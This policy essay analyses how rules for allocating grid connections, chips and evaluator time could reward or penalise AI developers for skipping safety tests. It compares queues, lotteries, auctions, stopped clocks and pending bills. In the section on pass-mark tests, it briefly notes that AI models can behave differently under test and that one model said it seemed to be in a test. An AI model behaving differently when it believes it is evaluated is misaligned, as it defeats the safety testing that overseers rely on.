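At present, a shortage of testing time seldom delays a release, as the case of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates. A legal requirement would stop releases from going ahead without testing, but it would also make evaluators' time far more valuable. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator with a long waiting list could be stricter with any one developer, but if developers could choose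 among evaluators, they would favour the quickest.

### Rules that apply only above a certain size

Many AI laws cover only large developers or models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would base developers' duties on their size and require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

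A company just below a threshold has a reason to stay there or to release its next model before crossing it. The effect on everyone else depends on how close the exempt companies are to the leaders. In the example of teams A and B, suppose the law requires A, the larger company, to choose a safety level of at least 0.7 and exempts B. A's score is then at most 0.1, so B can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster rises from 40 per cent to just over 60 per cent.

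If the minimum applied to both teams, B's best score would be −0.2, and A could raise its safety almost to 1 and still win. If B's capability were only 0.1, exempting it would do no harm, because A could be completely safe and B would still do better by letting A win. A size threshold is therefore safest while small developers are far behind. But company size doesn't reliably show how far behind a developer is, since a small company can sometimes come close to the leaders by building on published models.

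### Would licensing protect incumbents?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Fixed costs are a greater burden for a newcomer, and an established company already has lawyers and a record with the regulator. Some critics would also point to established firms' support for intervention. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test models before release. If such a body could block a release, a newcomer would need its rivals' approval to release a competing model.

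Licensing only the release of models could add to the leading companies' advantage. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post, argues that government restrictions may keep the strongest models inside the companies that built them. Those companies could use the models to speed up their own research while customers and smaller competitors waited. annawang's proposal covers internal use, partly because a model can be dangerous or valuable before anyone outside the company sees it.

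Supporters reply that rules for frontier models affect very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. These companies spend billions of dollars on chips and power, so even a $10 million evaluation would add little to a newcomer's costs. Supporters could also cite models of safety races. Armstrong and colleagues generally find more danger with more teams, and Gan finds that each company races harder as the number of companies grows. On that view, keeping some competitors out would make AI safer, but it would also give customers less choice and a few companies more power.

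The objection is strongest against caps and first-come queues, where a newcomer with a careful product could lose its chance because others applied first. It is weaker against a test that any developer may take, provided there are enough evaluators and incumbents do not write the test.

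## Allocation rules that do not reward speed over safety

A safety test can keep dangerous models off the market, but it doesn't determine who gets the next grid connection, shipment of chips or place with an evaluator. Drug regulators, airports, visa offices and fisheries have had to share out something scarce without rewarding only the fastest applicant, and applicants have found ways to exploit most of the rules these bodies tried.

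### Safety as a condition of entry

A regulator could score each applicant's safety plans and prefer the best, or it could set a safety test that every applicant must pass and then ignore safety when it picks the winner. Scoring rewards promises, and a panel may let strong finances outweigh weak safety plans. With a required test, a developer that skips it cannot win, however fast it moves. Skipping the test therefore lowers the chance of winning, so Δp in the rushing inequality is negative.

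The United States has long approved nuclear reactors in stages. A company needs permission to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a precedent for approving frontier AI in stages, with controls on training a model, releasing its weights and selling access to it. Before development began, a developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

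A pass mark gives applicants no reason to do more than pass, and some will design for the test itself. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AI models can behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test. Testers can reduce both problems by varying their tests and checking models again after release. When approval comes in stages, officials may also hesitate to refuse the final licence once a company has spent billions of dollars relying on the first.

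### Windows, lotteries and auctions

The first generic drug maker to challenge the patent on a brand-name drug can win 180 days free of competition from later generic versions. Companies had begun camping outside the FDA's offices to file first, so in 2003 the agency adopted a one-day application window and let everyone who filed on the first day share the 180 days. Companies no longer needed to camp, but they still had to have an application ready that day. To protect testing, an application window for AI developers would have to stay open longer than a thorough safety test takes.

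If too many applicants qualify, the regulator can draw lots. Applying early does not help in a lottery, but submitting extra entries does, as the FCC found with cellular licences. The American lottery for H-1B work visas had the same problem. Employers submitted about 781,000 registrations in 2023, and more than half were for workers with multiple registrations. The government then began selecting workers instead of registrations, and the total fell to about 480,000 the next year. An AI lottery would need to allow only one entry per corporate group, and officials would have to decide whether a developer and the cloud company that funds it count as one group.

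The regulator can also settle ties by auction. Requiring every bidder to pass the same test first reduces the hasty developer's advantage, and a cap keeps the richest bidder from taking everything. In its 2021 auction, the British regulator Ofcom barred any mobile operator from ending up with more than 37 per cent of the relevant spectrum. Bidders may try to get round such rules through affiliates. In a 2015 American auction, two companies in which DISH held 85 per cent stakes claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that DISH controlled both companies.

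Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) recommends allocating computing time through combinatorial auctions, in which participants bid for packages. One bidder might insist on an uninterrupted stretch, while another would let someone with an urgent job interrupt. Safety researchers whose experiments can pause might therefore get time cheaply, but the auction would not make the large bidders test more.

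### Stopped clocks and held places

American patent law gives drug companies back some of the patent time they lose to testing and review. Since 1984 a company has been able to extend a patent on a new drug by half the time it spent on human trials plus all the time the FDA spent on review, up to five years. Six years of trials and two of review would earn the full five years. The law subtracts any period in which the company did not pursue approval diligently, and the extended patent cannot run more than 14 years past approval. Because the company gets back only half of its trial time, it still has a reason not to drag out the trials.

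Milestone rules could treat AI safety work similarly. If a developer had 24 months to bring a data centre into service and spent six of them on required tests, its deadline would move to 30 months. The FCC refused to pause deadlines for satellite debris plans because it feared that speculators would never finish them. An AI regulator could reduce that risk by pausing the deadline only while an outside tester had the model and certified that work was under way.

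A related rule would hold a developer's place in line while it tested. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. A developer sure of its place could finish six months of tests during construction with little delay.

The generic-drug rule shows how applicants can abuse a held place. Some companies won the 180 days and then did not launch, sometimes because the brand's maker paid them to wait. Their delay could also keep later generics off the market. In 2003 Congress made companies forfeit the right in several circumstances, such as failing to win tentative approval within 30 months. A held place in an AI queue would also need an expiry date, along with evidence of a real project, such as annawang's proposed hash of a finished model.

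### Deadlines that count use, and penalties that grow

A deadline measured by use or quality is harder to meet with a token effort. American companies once kept their rights to trademarks by shipping a few boxes of a product they did not otherwise sell. Since 1989 the law has required genuine use in trade, "not made merely to reserve a right in a mark". Courts can apply such a standard case by case, but a regulator with thousands of licences usually wants a numerical test.

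Holders can also meet a use requirement wastefully. Airlines at busy European airports normally keep a take-off or landing slot only if they use it at least 80 per cent of the time. In December 2021, with few passengers flying, Lufthansa said it would have to run 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots, even though the EU had lowered the threshold. Ryanair replied that Lufthansa should sell the seats cheaply. Similarly, an AI developer that had to use its reserved power could run pointless calculations. The rule would also penalise a developer that paused a training run to investigate a fault, unless the regulator counted safety testing as use.

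The size of the penalty for missing a deadline affects how much people will risk to meet it, whatever the deadline measures. Suppose a 500-megawatt connection is worth $3 billion to a developer that needs three more months for safety tests, and skipping the tests would cost it $1 billion in lost business and lawsuits. If missing the deadline means losing the whole connection, the developer will skip the tests. If it loses 5 per cent of the capacity for each month of delay, it will do the tests, because three months' delay loses it only 75 megawatts, worth $450 million. The FCC's 2026 satellite rules follow the same logic. An operator that misses the halfway date loses priority but no satellites, and the bond it can forfeit at the final date grows with the number of satellites it has failed to launch. The danger is that a rich company will accept a small penalty to keep a rival out.

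### Tradable quotas and short leases

A tradable quota gives each holder a fixed share that it can use when it likes or sell. A developer with a guaranteed share of chips could stop to test a model without losing its share, much as sablefish crews with quotas could wait out a storm. The hardest part is distributing the shares in the first place. If a government bases them on past use, companies have a reason to build up their use beforehand, and if it sells them, the richest companies buy the most. The cap on total use must also be low enough to constrain companies. In the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, governments handed out more permits than companies needed, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero.

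Under a short lease, the holder gets capacity for a few months, returns what it does not use and can apply to renew. Some of the largest AI companies already accept something similar. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that SpaceX lets Anthropic and Google cancel their computing contracts with 90 days' notice. Short leases suit chips better than grid connections, because few investors would build a data centre if its power supply might lapse within a year.

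Chips could enforce such leases themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that work, it stops or slows down until its operator gets a new key. This kind of licence does not run down while a developer pauses to test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes licences that last for a fixed time, which are easier to withdraw but give their holder a reason not to pause. Licences measured in computation let companies store up unused allowances, so they would need a limit on how much anyone could hold.

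### One connection, two developers

Suppose developers A and B both want the same 500-megawatt connection. A developer normally needs a site to apply for one, and neither can afford a site until it has a new model on sale. B will have tested its model and bought a site by April. A could buy a site in January if it released its model untested, or in July after six months of full testing. Whoever loses waits two years for the next connection.

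Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that renting a gigawatt of AI chips costs about $12 billion a year. Renting out 500 megawatts for two years would therefore bring in about $12 billion. If a quarter of that is profit, winning the connection is worth $3 billion. Suppose also that releasing the untested model would do $10 billion of damage on average, and that A would bear $1 billion of it.

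Under a queue, A wins if it skips the tests, because January comes before April, but loses to B if it runs them. Skipping therefore gains A $3 billion and costs it $1 billion.

Under a readiness test, the connection goes to whoever first has land, deposits and equipment orders in place. Suppose both developers need eight months after buying a site. B is ready in December, while A is ready in September if it skips its tests and the following March if it runs them, so A gains as much by skipping as it did in the queue. But if B needed twelve months because it had ordered its transformers late, A would win even after testing, and skipping would only cost it $1 billion. The readiness test rewards A's better preparation, but A can test without losing the connection only when its lead is longer than the tests.

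Under a window with a safety condition, both developers must pass the same tests before applications close in October, and the utility then draws lots. If A tests, it has an even chance of winning, worth $1.5 billion. If it skips the tests, the utility rejects it and it still bears $1 billion of damage, leaving it $2.5 billion worse off than if it had tested. This result depends on the closing date and on the tests being genuine. If the window closed in May, A could not finish full tests in time. A hurried test that the regulator accepted would then raise A's chance from zero to one-half, and A would come out $500 million ahead by cutting corners.

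Under a stopped clock, a developer may claim the connection before it has a site, and then has three months to buy one, not counting time spent on certified tests. Suppose A claims the connection in January and tests until July. If testing time counted, A would miss the deadline and B would take over in April. Because it doesn't count, A still has its three months when the tests end. A gets the connection whether or not it tests, so skipping the tests would cost it $1 billion and gain it nothing.

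| Rule | If A tests | If A skips the tests | A's net gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | B wins | A wins | $2 billion |
| Readiness test, equal preparation time | B wins | A wins | $2 billion |
| Window with a safety condition | Each has an even chance | B wins | −$2.5 billion |
| Stopped clock | A wins | A wins | −$1 billion |

The table leaves out one cost of stopping the clock. B could have taken the connection in April, so the project may start three months later. Renting 500 megawatts of chips for three months would cost about $1.5 billion at ordinary prices, and $6.25 billion at the highest price Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report for large amounts of computing at short notice.

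A more valuable connection strengthens whichever incentive the rule creates. At that top price of $50 billion per gigawatt a year, and with the same profit share, winning would be worth $12.5 billion. Under a queue, A would gain $11.5 billion by skipping the tests, but under a window with a safety condition it would lose $7.25 billion.

### Published proposals that tie capacity to safety

The US government briefly had a policy of this kind for data-centre sites. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 (Federal Register, 2025) told the defence and energy departments to offer federal land for frontier AI data centres. Applicants had 30 days to submit proposals, and the departments would consider at least sixteen factors, one of which was safety and security. The leases would have required winners to follow security standards and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on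 evaluating models developed or run at the site.

The order therefore made safety both a scoring criterion and a condition. The condition was fairly weak, since it required cooperation with evaluators but no particular result. The leases also set targets to start construction by 1 January 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), so nobody can say how well the lease terms would have worked.

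In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a similar bargain. The government would speed up permits and help finance power stations for clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, companies would protect their AI systems against hackers working for foreign states. Fist argues that a company investing in this security alone risks falling behind its rivals, and that a shared requirement would make the investment commercially sensible. Security agencies would help write the standards and test the defences. The proposal covers theft and sabotage but does not require developers to test how their models behave.

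The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill from Senator Sanders, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, among other conditions. The Energy Department could inspect sites and refuse future permits to companies that broke the rules. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the sponsors say they want to slow AI down. The ban would cover projects already under construction, so developers would gain from finishing a project before the ban took effect, but not from only starting one.

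*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving the latest chips only to companies that join a safety scheme, which would require them to notify the government of large training runs and share their test results. The paper argues that the burden would be light because only a few companies can train frontier models, and they do so once or twice a year. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a system in which a developer would have to pass an audit to get a licence for a very large training run, and the chips would enforce the licence requirement.

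The AI Futures Project has proposed the largest tradable quota. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that countries would cap their production of robots and computing power, then auction permits that buyers could resell. Because companies buy permits before they build, the cap is harder to evade than a tax on what they already own. In the scenario, the cap allows production to grow fourfold each year, and the United States may have chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s in 2032. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how each country would audit the other's licensed data centres.

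The permits would go to the highest bidder regardless of how carefully it tested, so this plan relies on the cap and the monitoring for safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable computing allowances, but its aims are to reward efficiency and widen access.

Three bills in Congress would make a model's release conditional on safety. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for testing. A revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

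The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Its sponsors announced it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them, so a developer might not have to reserve a place with an evaluator months ahead. The draft would also let the government make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. Most provisions would start only after 18 months, which gives developers time to release models first, but emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately.

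Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would also use permits. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide who could work on "advanced" AI. The department could adjust this definition as the technology improved, and would have full access to developers' data centres.

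| Proposal | What a developer would get | Condition | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 (revoked) | A federal site | Security standards and cooperation on model evaluations | Defence and energy departments, with Commerce |
| Special Compute Zones | Fast permits and finance | Defences against state hackers | Federal agencies under an AI infrastructure "czar" |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Permission to build | A law requiring approval of AI products | Energy Department |
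| Chip access scheme | The newest chips | Notice of training runs, shared test results | The national government |
| AI 2040 | Tradable permits to build compute | A capped total and monitored sites | The United States and China, auditing each other |
| SAFE AI Act | Permission to use or release a model | Federal safety standards | Commerce Department |

### Would rivalry swamp the rules?

Developers were cutting their testing before any government proposed to ration licences, so allocation rules cannot be the main cause of their haste. The 500-megawatt example leaves out what A would earn by selling its model six months sooner. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can each earn more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models. At that rate, if A already runs 500 megawatts of chips, it would earn about $25 billion in six months.

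Suppose releasing the new model early would raise those sales by 8 per cent, or $2 billion, at no extra cost. A would then gain $1 billion by skipping the tests under the stopped clock, and its gain in the queue would double to $4 billion. It would still lose $500 million under the window with a safety condition. If early release raised sales by 20 per cent, A would gain from skipping the tests under all four rules.

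The objection is therefore right that a good allocation rule cannot make a developer careful if the commercial reward for rushing is large enough. But by the same arithmetic, a queue can add billions of dollars to that reward. Changing one rule greatly reduced risky behaviour in the sablefish fleet, though once its crews held quotas, they had no reward for speed comparable to an AI developer's.

A test that applies to everyone also reduces the commercial reward for speed, because a careful developer no longer loses ground to a rival that skips it. Many people in the industry seem to want a common limit. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing commits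 a company to little, so the statement is modest evidence that these companies would accept a binding rule.

### Conditions that become a formality

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria for judging an internal model safe enough to help develop its successor. Lorica is generally sceptical of new AI regulation, but supporters of regulation have similar worries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that the market of private safety assessors proposed in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would take years to set up, and that developers would still decide whether to release dangerous models.

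Short deadlines make superficial testing more likely. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Because few auditors are qualified and developers share one deadline, a developer may hire whoever is available.

Regulators can avoid part of the problem by setting conditions they can check. They could ask whether outside testers had the model for at least 20 business days, whether the hash of the released weights matches that of the tested weights, and whether the developer fixed or disclosed the faults that testers found. A model could meet all these conditions and still be dangerous, because they measure the developer's effort. But they would do the narrower job of an allocation rule, which is to stop a developer from gaining a place in line by skipping testing.

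Self-reporting on safety would not be enough. Straight Path's shareholders still made billions of dollars after the company filed false reports about construction, so penalties for false safety reports would have to exceed the value of the capacity.

### Testing as an excuse to hold capacity

A company that wanted to keep a connection from its rivals could go on testing. A holding fee would not deter it if the connection was valuable. At $5 million a month, three years of delay would cost $180 million, while the connection in the example was worth $3 billion. A fee high enough to stop such a company would also punish an honest developer that found a serious fault.

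Limiting the pause works better. If the clock could stop for at most six months, or longer only when an outside tester asked for more time, a speculator could delay others by months instead of years. A developer with an unusually difficult problem would sometimes lose its place, so the limit should probably allow for the longest tests that evaluators normally run. The regulator could also let others use the capacity during the pause. This is fairly easy with chips, which a cloud company can rent out by the hour, but hard with a site where only the holder has a building.

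### Rivals abroad

Many officials worry that safety conditions would let China overtake American developers. That risk depends on whether a rule reduces the total capacity in use or only decides who gets it. If two American companies want the same 500 megawatts, choosing the one that has tested its model leaves the country with just as much computing power. The country loses only the time that the capacity sits idle and any delay to the models. A window that the utility runs while it is still building the power line may add no idle time.

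Caps and moratoriums do reduce the total, so the objection is stronger against them. Sanders's bill would address this by banning exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, and the Commerce Department would enforce the ban. That would slow countries that depend on American technology, but it would give China another reason to develop its own. The bill also cites 2026 statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that they would support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined.

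An international cap would be hard to negotiate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the AI Futures Project's advice, argues that there is no obvious way to split a robot allowance between the United States and China. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan lacks real procedures for making decisions.

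Controls built into chips would not remove the need for agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a country or company willing to break the rules openly could move its work to chips without the controls. The paper suggests that the controls are more promising when combined with other ways of checking that nobody is running large training projects elsewhere. Until governments can make such checks, adopting the rules that only decide who goes first puts them at much less risk of falling behind than adopting the rules that make everyone stop.
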